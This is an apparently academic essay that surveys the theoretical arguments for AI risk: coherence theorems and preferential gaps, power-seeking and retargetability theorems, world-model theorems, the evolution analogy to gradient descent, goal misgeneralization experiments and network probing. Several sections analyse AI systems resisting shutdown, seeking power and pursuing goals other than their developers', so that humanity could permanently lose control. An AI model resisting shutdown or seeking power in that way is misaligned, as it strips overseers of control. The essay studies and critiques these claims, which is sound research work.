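Writers on AI safety often claim that "coherence theorems" show an agent must either maximize expected utility or be liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that none of the theorems they cite shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about such strategies. The "complete class theorem" is, but it assumes, rather than proves, that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

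Completeness is the doubtful assumption. Suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer either one. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. But you might still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps can't be represented as maximizing expected utility, because an expected utility maximizer prefers whichever option has higher expected utility, and if two options are equal, a small bonus to one makes the maximizer prefer it.

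There is also a money pump for gaps in preferences. Suppose an agent owns the egg and a dollar. It trades them for the album, though it has no preference between the two options. Then it trades the album for the egg alone, again without a preference, and so has lost a dollar for nothing.

However, the agent's preferences never forced it to make either trade. Thornley points out that it could follow the rule of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would keep the album rather than trade it for the egg alone. Thornley proves that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. This also matters for the other conditions, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume Completeness.

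A commenter on the essay replied with a theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If a trader can't profit by taking the agent through a series of moves back to where it started, then the agent's preferences don't form a cycle. Thornley accepts the proof but says it doesn't show that the agent maximizes utility. It rules out only cycles, and by putting a price on every move it assumes Completeness, meaning that the agent's preferences have no gaps. The commenter agreed that the usual theorems need Completeness, but thought it unfair to expect an informal summary of a theorem to list every assumption.

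Defenders can also argue that following the rule amounts to changing one's preferences, because an agent committed to keeping the album now acts as if it prefers the album to the egg. I think this is half right. During one series of trades, the agent may well look like an ordinary utility maximizer. But if it had started with the album and never owned the egg and the dollar, the rule would let it swap the album for the egg. So to predict its choice, we need to know what it has turned down before as well as what is on offer now.

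Gaps in a system's preferences could matter for safety. A system with a gap between staying on and being shut down might not resist shutdown just for a slightly better chance of finishing its work. Money-pump arguments don't show that such a system is impossible or must waste resources.

### A utility function for almost anything

Even if capable agents maximize utility, knowing this may help us very little in predicting what they will do. The agent that paid three dollars to get back to A maximizes its utility if we assign 1 to the exact history in which it makes those three trades and 0 to every other history. We could do the same for a system that lets people switch it off, or for one that locks them out of the building. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that we may be able to assign a utility function and beliefs even to a policy that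 chooses actions at random.

This is compatible with the money-pump argument, which is meant to show that agents that don't maximize utility can be led to lose money. That argument assumes that the agent cares about A, B, C and money, but not about which trades it has made. For someone who enjoys trading for its own sake, three dollars may be a reasonable price for the trades.

Defenders can therefore restrict what utility may depend on. If a company trains a system to make money by trading shares, we can expect a good one not to keep buying and selling the same shares at a loss. This is a real prediction, but it relies on knowing what the system is trying to achieve, and we can't learn that from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The commenter who offered Thornley a theorem similarly thinks that coherence arguments can't establish the risk from AI by themselves, because we also need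 to know why an AI system would be goal-directed. The commenter thinks there are plausible reasons why it would be, but that they don't come from coherence arguments.

### Why most goals favour staying on

The power-seeking theorems concern what agents with different goals have in common. Suppose an AI system can bring about one of four outcomes. One is being shut down, and the other three are possible only if it stays on. We draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, and the system picks the outcome with the highest reward. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the system stays on three times in four. If staying on made 99 outcomes possible instead of three, it would stay on 99 times in 100.

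In 2021, Alexander Turner and co-authors proved more generally that, in environments with finitely many states and certain symmetries, most reward functions make it best to stay alive and keep options open. They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average over a wide range of reward functions.

The argument also works without random draws. Any reward function that puts shutdown first can be turned into three that favour staying on, by swapping shutdown's reward with that of each other outcome in turn. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 5, 3 and 0 to shutdown and the three other outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and the other 18 favour staying on.

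Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the system doesn't have to choose the best outcome either. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. A procedure is retargetable if we can redirect it by rearranging its setting, which is a precise version of the idea in Flint's definition. Suppose every setting that leads to shutdown has three rearranged versions that lead to something else, with no version counted twice. Then at least three times as many settings lead away from shutdown as towards it.

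Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Pac-Man. A player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. A player who always picks the outcome with the highest reward will survive under most reward functions. A program that takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1 also survives for most numbers. Hardly anyone would call that program an agent, but the theorem applies to it. The theorem doesn't apply to a program that heads for the ghost whatever number it gets.

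Two retargetable procedures can also support opposite predictions about survival, depending on whether we can redirect them towards immediate actions or later outcomes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player begins with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. If changing the setting redirects its choice of immediate action, most settings will make it take one of the other four actions and die. If changing the setting redirects its choice among later outcomes, most settings will make it climb down, because nearly all of those outcomes require it to be alive.

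A system needs some competence before it can be redirected towards distant outcomes. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards could direct it to anything outside. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, was much better at exploring, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be much more retargetable. They speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and will therefore tend to produce systems that seek power in the real world.

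### Trained goals are not random draws

Even if most settings of a training process produce systems that avoid shutdown, the next system a company builds may not avoid it, because that depends on which setting the company uses. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this the problem of designer neutrality. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, but a theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgment.

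Suppose a company trains a system to accept being shut down, and this works 95 per cent of the time, a made-up figure. In the other 5 per cent, the system's goals are like random draws over the four outcomes. The chance that it prefers some other outcome to shutdown is then 0.05 × 0.75, or just under 4 per cent. The 0.75 comes from the theorem, but the answer depends far more on the 0.05, which the theorem does not supply.

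Thorstad also reports work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that only a few tendencies follow if we assume little about designers: preserving options, preserving one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. This is some support for expecting agents to avoid being shut down, but it falls well short of predicting that they will try to take over.

Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people. Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe need the third claim, and a proof that staying switched on is usually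 the best move in a small mathematical model doesn't establish it.

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds a reason to think that language models' goals won't resemble random draws. Earlier systems sometimes learned crude goals, as when an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that a model that has learned from text on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make that sort of mistake. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible reasons. I find this only mildly reassuring, because a model that recognizes the problem when asked about it directly might still not avoid it during a long task.

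Turner and Tadepalli can reply that they never claimed to prove that companies will build dangerous systems. They say their results aren't concerning if the system shares human interests, and don't apply if its decision-making isn't retargetable.

A better reply is that designers' choices can also make a system more likely to prefer something to shutdown. Suppose a company rewards a system only for finishing its tasks, which it can't do once it is shut down. If the system learns to care about exactly what the company rewards, shutdown will never be its best outcome, and the chance that it prefers something else is 100 per cent, rather than 75. So the objection to random draws gives us no reason to think the true figure is below 75 per cent, though it does give us reason to study what developers reward and what systems learn from it.

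The figure of three in four also depends on how we count outcomes, as did the number of bits in Yudkowsky's measure of optimization. If a goal depends only on whether the system is on or off, there are two outcomes, and a randomly drawn goal favours each half the time. A similar issue arises in Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of Montezuma's Revenge. If rewards depend on the whole screen, leaving the first room makes far more outcomes available, but if they depend only on items such as keys and swords, the argument has to be about swapping the items' values. To apply the theorem to a real system, we would need to know which features of the world the system's goals depend on.

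In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim may not help much with prediction. That seems right to me. The theorems give us a good reason to test whether a system avoids being shut down, but we can't use them to predict the result.

### What competence reveals

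The result of Richens and colleagues is about what an agent knows, and it makes no assumption about whether the agent is rational. Instead, they assume that it is good at achieving goals. They imagine an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. The agent meets the condition if, for every goal with a depth of up to n,

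chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

The number δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent would fix a machine 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must fix it at least 72 per cent of the time.

We can use such an agent's choices to work out approximately how its environment behaves. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30 per cent of the time. We tell the robot to push the door ten times, closing it after each success. Before it starts, it must take one of two actions to choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most r times or more than r times.

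If r is 2, the chance of "at most 2" is about 38 per cent, so a good robot will choose "more than 2". If r is 3, the chance of "at most 3" is about 65 per cent, so it will choose that. The robot's choice changes at 3 out of 10, so we can infer that the door opens roughly 30 per cent of the time. If the true figure were 60 per cent, the choice would change at 6. We can repeat this for every action in every state without looking inside the robot. Richens and colleagues call the resulting set of estimates a world model.

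They prove a limit on how wrong each estimate can be. If the true probability is P, then

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The test with ten pushes has a depth of 21, one step for the first action and two for each push and its result. If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.15 at this depth, about 0.05 at a depth of 201, and about 0.015 at 2,001. Greater depth can also make up for a lack of skill. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate at a depth of 201 has the same error bound as a perfect agent at a depth of 21.

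The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action causes an accident one time in a thousand, then with a depth of 201 and δ = 0.1, the estimate could be wrong by 0.0033, more than three times the true probability. So a robot could be very capable by this standard and still treat the accident as impossible.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. If a robot cares only about whether the door opens on the next step, it just needs to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. It will push if pushing is better, whether that works 30 per cent of the time or 90. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at such goals, its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities. The theorem therefore depends on the agent pursuing goals with several steps, not just on its being good at getting what it wants.

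They also tried their method on agents that didn't meet the condition. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on different amounts of experience in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with depth at about the rate expected from the theorem. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny.

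The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every situation and goal would also meet the condition. Researchers have found signs of planning inside some trained networks, but that evidence is separate from the theorem.

### How demanding is the condition?

Hardly any real system is good at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a memoryless, deterministic and suboptimal policy can't keep to any fixed δ below 1 once goals are deep enough. This can happen if small mistakes build up. For example, an agent that does 1 per cent worse than the best agent at each of 500 steps will succeed less than 1 per cent as often.

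This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, because they fix the depth in advance. Their proof also needs only a small set of goals like the bets about the door. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything, as long as δ is less than one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the requirement on performance, so that the agent has to do well only on average over the bets.

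But these bets are unusual goals. To choose well between "at most 3" and "more than 3", an agent needs to know roughly how often the door opens, so its choice unsurprisingly reveals this. Cifuentes describes an extreme case in which every state looks the same to the agent. The best it can do is choose a bet, then move at random until the environment settles the bet. It only has to understand which bet is more likely to win.

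The theorem adds that a particular set of simple goals, taken together, covers the whole environment. Ordinary tasks may not. Nayebi says that no theorem can guarantee that an agent represents distinctions its goals never test. If a model is excellent at booking flights, we can infer that it has learned a good deal about booking websites, at least where a mistake would have made it fail, but not that it can predict what would happen if it deleted the airline's database.

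Lu and colleagues respond by testing an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may need to understand what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but not what every other button does. If it does well on bets about a particular transition, they can show that the estimate we recover for that transition is accurate, even if the agent does very badly elsewhere. A practical drawback is that the tester must already know the true probability to certify the agent's estimate.

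### Do the theorems apply to agents?

Each theorem covers a different class of systems, and none of those classes matches "agent" as people ordinarily use the word. The theorems therefore don't combine into one argument that capable agents have utility functions, that most utility functions favour staying on, and that these agents know enough about the world to manage it.

A firm can have circular preferences even when each of its directors has consistent ones. Suppose a company has three directors. One prefers expanding to merging and merging to selling. Another prefers merging to selling and selling to expanding, and the third prefers selling to expanding and expanding to merging. If the board votes on two options at a time, a majority prefers expanding to merging, merging to selling, and selling to expanding. Money pumps exploit this kind of circle, yet we can often predict a firm well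 by treating it as an agent.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar is an agent on some definitions, but the world-model theorem doesn't apply to it because it can't take on a wide range of goals. The theorem doesn't apply to natural selection either, because there is no way to set it a goal to achieve in 21 steps. The program that chooses according to a number from 1 to 6 meets the conditions of the retargetability theorem, but it isn't an agent on any stricter definition.

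The theorems are also hard to combine. The money-pump argument is supposed to show that an agent has some utility function, but it doesn't show what that function depends on. The power-seeking theorems require goals to be about outcomes and to vary in the right way from one system to another. A system that valued shutting down on request could still have a consistent utility function.

Language models that carry out long tasks come closest to meeting the conditions of the retargetability and world-model theorems. A new instruction can give such a model a different goal, and many of these goals have several steps. The theorems would therefore support a narrower category, such as systems that reliably achieve many different long-term goals in a particular environment, better than they support "agent". We could expect such a system to represent how its environment works wherever its success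 depends on that information. But whether it would resist being switched off would depend on its goals.

We usually have to experiment on a real system to find out whether it meets the conditions. Testing for preferential gaps means offering the system the same choice with and without a small bonus, and again after it has turned down different things. Testing whether a training process is retargetable means changing the rewards and training again, which is affordable for a small model but rarely for the largest ones. Changing a model's instructions is much cheaper, but it shows only how the finished model responds to instructions, not what other rewards would have produced.

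*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that watching an agent, even forever, may not reveal how much of its shortfall is due to false beliefs and how much to a narrow search. In the proof, an agent has three possible actions but considers only the first two, and it believes that all three lead to failure. It always takes the first, which does fail, so its beliefs about what it actually does are correct. The third action would have succeeded, but how much of the shortfall is due to each cause depends on what would have happened if the agent had taken the second action, which it never does.

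The bets devised by Richens and colleagues avoid this problem because the tester chooses the goals, but they become impractical as the environment grows. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate, and trying 50 values of r for each would take 100,000 questions. Nobody can even list the states that an agent with a web browser might encounter. Researchers have to test a small sample of goals and decide how far to trust the agent on the rest, so they again face the problem of projecting from observed cases to unobserved ones.

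## Evidence from comparing natural selection with machine learning

We can't work out from the theorems which goals a trained system will have. The best-known argument about this relies on a comparison with evolution:

1. Natural selection is an optimizer that favours whatever spreads an organism's genes.
2. It produced humans, who mostly don't aim to spread their genes.
3. Gradient descent is an optimizer too.
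4. So gradient descent will produce AI systems that don't aim at what their developers trained them to do.

In 2007, Yudkowsky described organisms as "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". A taste for sugar helped our ancestors survive, and we still have it now that sugar harms many of us. By 2022 he was using humans as evidence that training a system on an exact objective doesn't give the system that objective.

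Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the comparison central to "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the chapter's use of evolution as a cautionary tale. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that enjoying sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, until technology gave us Oreos and Doritos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI to fail in a similar way. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers, because developers push a system towards the behaviour they want without knowing which internal structures produce it.

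The second step is a claim about what people aim at. Most people care a great deal about their children, but hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible. People use contraception, and few men volunteer to donate sperm. This doesn't mean that humans have done badly by evolution's measure, since there are more than eight billion of us.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to the first step because evolution is not a person and has no goals. It also shows how to repair the argument by comparing fitness with a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The third step is harder to repair, since we need a reason to think that two processes will have similar products because both are optimizers.

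### Where the category came from

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky describes how he arrived at the general idea of an "optimization process". He had seen human intelligence and natural selection only as opposites. Then a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that restricts which outcomes can happen, gave him a third example to compare with these two. He generalized from all three to any process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

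Three examples are a small sample, especially since one is fictional and one of the two real ones produced the other. In the same essay, Yudkowsky also says that natural selection and intelligence are "almost absolutely different in a number of important ways", and is annoyed by people who lump them together. The idea could still be a good one, since good concepts can come from anywhere, including a story, but it has to be tested.

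### Hanson and Yudkowsky on untested abstractions

The economist Robin Hanson pressed this point in 2008, in a debate with Yudkowsky about whether an AI system could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their essays.

In "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson argues that inventing abstractions is far too easy, so we should test them on familiar cases before we apply them to distant ones. For example, if someone proposes that a new kind of matter fills the huge voids in the distant universe, we should ask where we could find or make some nearby. Since we can always divide up the world in a new way, Hanson wants to know whether a new division gives us insights that we couldn't easily get from other divisions.

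Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only abstractions that they could have tested before it appeared. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. Someone could therefore follow Hanson's advice and still be unprepared for an event as important as the appearance of human intelligence.

Yudkowsky replied at greater length the next day in "Underconstrained Abstractions". He says that he uses concepts he can check against history when possible, but that this is only one method among several, because the same history usually fits more than one abstraction. His example is Moore's Law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. We could describe this as growth over time, as the result of exponentially growing investment, or as the result of human researchers thinking at a certain speed. All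 three fit the past, but they imply different outcomes if the researchers themselves had been running on the latest chips.

He makes a similar complaint about an economic model in which people create new ideas by combining old ones three at a time. With 100 ideas there are 161,700 such combinations, far more than anyone could explore. But the model's predictions use only the assumption that there are more ideas than people to explore them, so their success would support that assumption and not the account of how ideas combine.

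Hanson answered that hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing theories of economic growth against data and each other, and that we can't trust an untested abstraction just because it would be convenient. He thought Yudkowsky's own claims about evolution needed the same testing. Yudkowsky had argued that natural selection did not run into diminishing returns when it enlarged the brain, partly because a human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hanson replied that this evidence was far from enough to support the claim.

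Yudkowsky then applied the standard to Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a tested theory before it counted as untested. Hanson said he had used the simplest standard model of growth, but he didn't give a general rule.

Hanson's advice resembles Goodman's idea of entrenchment, the record of successful use that favours "green" over "grue". Yudkowsky's reply resembles Goodman's riddle, but Yudkowsky's rival descriptions of Moore's Law all use ordinary words, so entrenchment doesn't help us choose between them.

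Two points count against the inference from evolution. First, the concept of an "optimizer" has no long record of use in successful predictions about the minds that optimizers produce. Second, the human case fits at least three generalizations about what produces minds with aims other than the one optimized for: optimizers do, optimizers without foresight do, or processes that select genomes do. Only the first two apply to gradient descent, and the human case gives us no reason to prefer either of them to the third.

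Hanson has kept to this view. In *Vet Abstractions* he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they use untested abstractions. One check he suggests is to apply two related abstractions to the same case and compare the results. For instance, we could treat training a network first as optimization and then as something like animal learning, and see whether both lead us to expect the same behaviour.

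The argument resumed in 2021, when Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed why AI might be hard to make safe. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on the abstraction of self-improvement, and that such abstractions tend to apply less well in the messy real world. Yudkowsky replied that good abstractions still apply, with some messiness around them. He thought his argument about self-improvement had been correct but about the wrong subject, because AI first made rapid progress in a more boring way, through much more computing power. Ngo answered that an argument becomes incorrect if it also assumes that nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant. That seems right, and it applies to "optimizer" too. Even if optimizers in general tend to produce minds with different aims, some other feature of training could matter more.

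Ngo also asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. It shows abilities that evolved for one sort of life working in a very different setting. But nobody had used the theory to predict it, so it doesn't meet Ngo's request for successful predictions.

### When selection follows the gradient

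There is a mathematical connection between natural selection and gradient descent, which would give "optimizer" more content if it held for real organisms. Suppose a genome is a list of numbers that can vary smoothly, like the parameters of a network. A mutation changes the numbers slightly, and the mutant replaces its parent with

probability = ½ + k × (change in fitness)

where k is the strength of selection. For small mutations, the change in fitness depends only on the gradient, which lists how steeply fitness rises with each number. If mutations have no preferred direction, then

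average change in the genome = k × (variance of mutations) × gradient

On average, selection moves the genome in the direction that raises fitness fastest. Similarly, gradient descent moves a model's parameters in the direction that reduces error fastest.

For example, suppose fitness rises by 3 for each unit of trait A and by 1 for each unit of trait B. Each mutation raises or lowers one trait by 0.01, with all four possibilities equally likely, and k is 1. Mutants with more A replace their parents 53 per cent of the time, and those with less A do so 47 per cent of the time. For B the figures are 51 and 49 per cent. The average change is then 0.00015 in A and 0.00005 in B, the same three-to-one ratio as in the gradient. But each replacement moves the genome by 0.01, more than sixty times the average change, so the direction of any single step is mostly chance.

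The result depends on several assumptions:

- Fitness is a fixed, smooth function of the genome. In nature it shifts with the organism's surroundings.
- Mutations are small and unbiased.
- The population stays together. Real populations sometimes split into species that evolve in different directions.
- Organisms don't learn, pass on a culture or choose their mates.
- Genes don't compete with one another inside the same organism.

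Some mismatches are minor, such as the size and randomness of the steps, which also vary between the versions of gradient descent that engineers use. Leaving out learning matters more, because the inference is about what humans want, and we acquire many of our desires by learning. A model without learning can't explain why those desires differ from fitness.

Even if the numbers changed in exactly the same way in both processes, that wouldn't show that their products are similar, because the numbers have different effects. A gene affects behaviour indirectly, by helping to build a body and a brain that then learns, whereas a network's parameters directly determine how it turns an input into an output. We can use the mathematics to predict that both processes will tend to improve their scores by small steps and may get stuck where no small step helps, but not to predict the aims of what they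 produce.

### Pope's objection

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues from a difference between evolution and AI development. Evolution shaped how brains learn, but what each brain learned over its lifetime was lost at death, except for what passed to others through culture. AI developers instead adjust the model itself and keep the result.

Pope first disputes the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI systems' abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did, while the methods for keeping the systems safe stop working. He thinks culture explains the human leap. If a brain makes just two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

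These numbers are guesses, and the calculation gives a brain's update the same weight as a step of evolution (Pope thinks it probably deserves more). But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still be about a hundred times faster.

AI training doesn't discard learning on a comparable scale, so developers can't make a similar gain by preserving it. To waste that much, a developer would have to run billions of steps of learning, throw away the result, make one small change to the design and start again. Pope mentions a method with an inner and an outer learning process, but the inner one used only 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

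Pope also disputes the usual story about goals, in which evolution "trained" humans in one environment and they then behaved differently in another. Pope argues that people today have new brains that learned in a modern environment, where eating ice cream was rewarding, and not on the savannah. On this view, ancestral and modern humans are two training runs with different results, so eating junk food doesn't show that a trained system will change its behaviour when we move it somewhere new.

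Ngo had already raised the point about culture in 2021, in another of his conversations with Yudkowsky. They were discussing the argument that AI systems will leap ahead because humans did, which Ngo had found fairly compelling until he looked into the details and saw that a sharp change in culture was part of the cause. Yudkowsky answered that AI will have advantages humans lacked, since people can't enlarge their brains or join them together, and that the right lesson from humans is to expect some strange thresholds in AI's development too. This warning is sensible, but it would apply to any complicated history, with or without an optimizer. Pope agrees that AI could advance very quickly, by doing AI research or by improving its own training data, and thinks we should study those processes directly.

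The objection about goals is less decisive. Adults who move to a country with cheap fast food may eat too much of it, although they grew up without it. Pope could say that these adults are still learning, but so are many AI systems. A language model learns from the conversation it is having, so we could compare its parameters to a genome and the conversation to a lifetime. We could also compare the inborn rewards in a human brain to the reward model that companies often use in training, which is a second network that scores the language model's answers. Each comparison is reasonable for some purposes, but they give different predictions about where failures will occur.

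Another difference favours Pope. Natural selection could hardly have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model already has some concept of what people want before its developers train it to be helpful. It may not adopt that as its aim, but its developers avoid one obstacle that evolution faced.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* responds to all such objections by claiming that any method of growing a superintelligence is likely to run into complications, including methods with no parallel in biology. If so, the differences between evolution and training don't matter much. But then evolution only illustrates the claim about "any method", which needs evidence of its own.

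### The record of predictions

Pope's criticism would matter less if the comparison with evolution had a good record. In *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, Thomas Kwa lists facts about machine learning that fit the comparison. Models can overfit their training data, as species can become too specialized to do well outside their niche. A model trained on one task and then another often forgets the first, and species lose structures they no longer need. Making a model resistant to attack usually reduces its performance somewhat, as antibiotic resistance makes bacteria less fit when no antibiotics are present.

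Another participant, 1a3orn, replies that finding such matches afterwards is weak evidence, and that the brain is a better comparison. Engineers have borrowed from neuroscience to design networks that process images and systems that replay past experience, but 1a3orn knew of no similar case for evolution. Engineers have taken some ideas from evolution too, breeding populations of networks by copying and varying the best ones. Kwa also suggests that evolution may predict general facts, which researchers can't publish as inventions.

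They also disagree about the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training. Kwa had compared it to the mutation rate, since both have an intermediate best value. 1a3orn objected that the best learning rate usually falls during training, and that he knew of nothing similar in evolution. Kwa answered that more complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates, so someone clever could have predicted the fall. He may be right, but nobody seems to have made that prediction, and an analogy that we can adjust to fit either result doesn't predict anything.

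Yudkowsky's record of predictions doesn't add much evidence. Ngo asked him whether, between 2008 and 2015, he had made predictions about what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky said that none especially came to mind, and that his view of the future didn't imply he should know.

The best candidate for a successful prediction concerns goals. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and co-authors reported experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the far right. They called this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

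Hubinger had described nearly the same failure beforehand, in 2021, with his example of a maze-solver that might be looking for green arrows instead of exits. But later findings, and one from the same experiments, suggest that the category "optimizer" contributed very little to the successful prediction.

Langosco and co-authors found that placing the coin at random in just a few per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In 2023 Alexander Turner and co-authors studied a related network, which had learned to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so it hadn't simply learned one wrong goal. In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek and co-authors compared ways of choosing training levels in simple grid worlds. Choosing levels at random led to misgeneralization when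 few of them distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. Favouring levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible performance made misgeneralization less common. Both methods trained agents by optimization, so whether a method is an optimizer can't explain the difference in their results.

| Prediction | When made | Result so far | What explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models do badly outside the conditions of their training | Afterwards | Often true | The training data are a limited sample |
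| Models lose old skills when they learn new ones | Afterwards | Often true | New changes overwrite old ones |
| Agents may pursue something that merely accompanied the reward | Before | True in small experiments | Several goals earn the same reward in training |
| AI abilities will leap ahead as human abilities did | Before | Unsettled | In humans, probably culture |
| Superhuman AI will not pursue what its developers trained it to pursue | Before | Untested | Disputed |

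The third prediction depends on something narrower than being an optimizer. It applies when something selects systems by their results, several different aims would produce equally good results, and the situation then changes. This can happen without much optimization. For example, a company that hires everyone who passes a typing test may end up with people who practised only the test passage. An optimizer can also fail to meet these conditions, as Flint's program for finding the square root of 2 does, because it doesn't produce anything with aims.

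Knowing the narrower feature also helps us fix the problem. If training rewards two goals equally, we should add cases where the goals call for different actions, and the CoinRun experiments suggest that a few may be enough. We couldn't have learned this from the fact that gradient descent is an optimizer. The CoinRun results don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, though, who expect powerful AI systems to have options that no training could include, just as our ancestors never encountered Doritos. We can't learn from evolution whether developers could anticipate enough of those options, because that depends on how AI systems are trained.

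Selective breeding is closer than natural selection to what AI companies do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that if the smartest friendly humans carefully bred people for friendliness, the programme might not fail until the people it produced were far more capable than anyone alive today. Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. When people choose which systems to keep, they can favour obedience, as they did with dogs.

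Breeding and natural selection are both optimization, but people who compare machine learning to breeding expect very different AI systems from people who compare it to natural selection. The breeding comparison isn't entirely reassuring either. Pugs have trouble breathing because breeders wanted flat faces. Breeders also can't select for behaviour they don't see, so a dog that obeys its owner perfectly may still steal food when alone in the kitchen.

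## Evidence from inside trained networks

Researchers can record and change every number inside a neural network, so they can test whether networks that behave like optimizers share an internal mechanism, as Boyd's account would require. Search is the main candidate because it is part of the narrow definition of "optimizer". If a puzzle-solving network, a chess network and a language model all compared possible futures in the same way, a discovery about one would be good evidence about the others.

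### How researchers look inside

As a network processes an input, it produces lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to predict some quantity from the activations, such as the direction a robot is about to turn. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activations contain information about that quantity.

But the network may not use this information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, but continuing the sequence doesn't require a plan.

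Researchers therefore also change activations directly, by setting some to zero, adding a pattern associated with a different outcome (steering), or swapping in activations recorded on another input (patching). If adding the pattern for "left" makes the robot turn left, the network uses that pattern to control the robot's direction.

Hanna and Ameisen say that a language model plans only if it has a representation of some later word that does two things. The representation must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning, and make it choose earlier words that prepare for that word, which they call backward planning. Someone telling a joke does both by keeping the punchline in mind and setting it up.

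### Routes in a puzzle game

The most detailed evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

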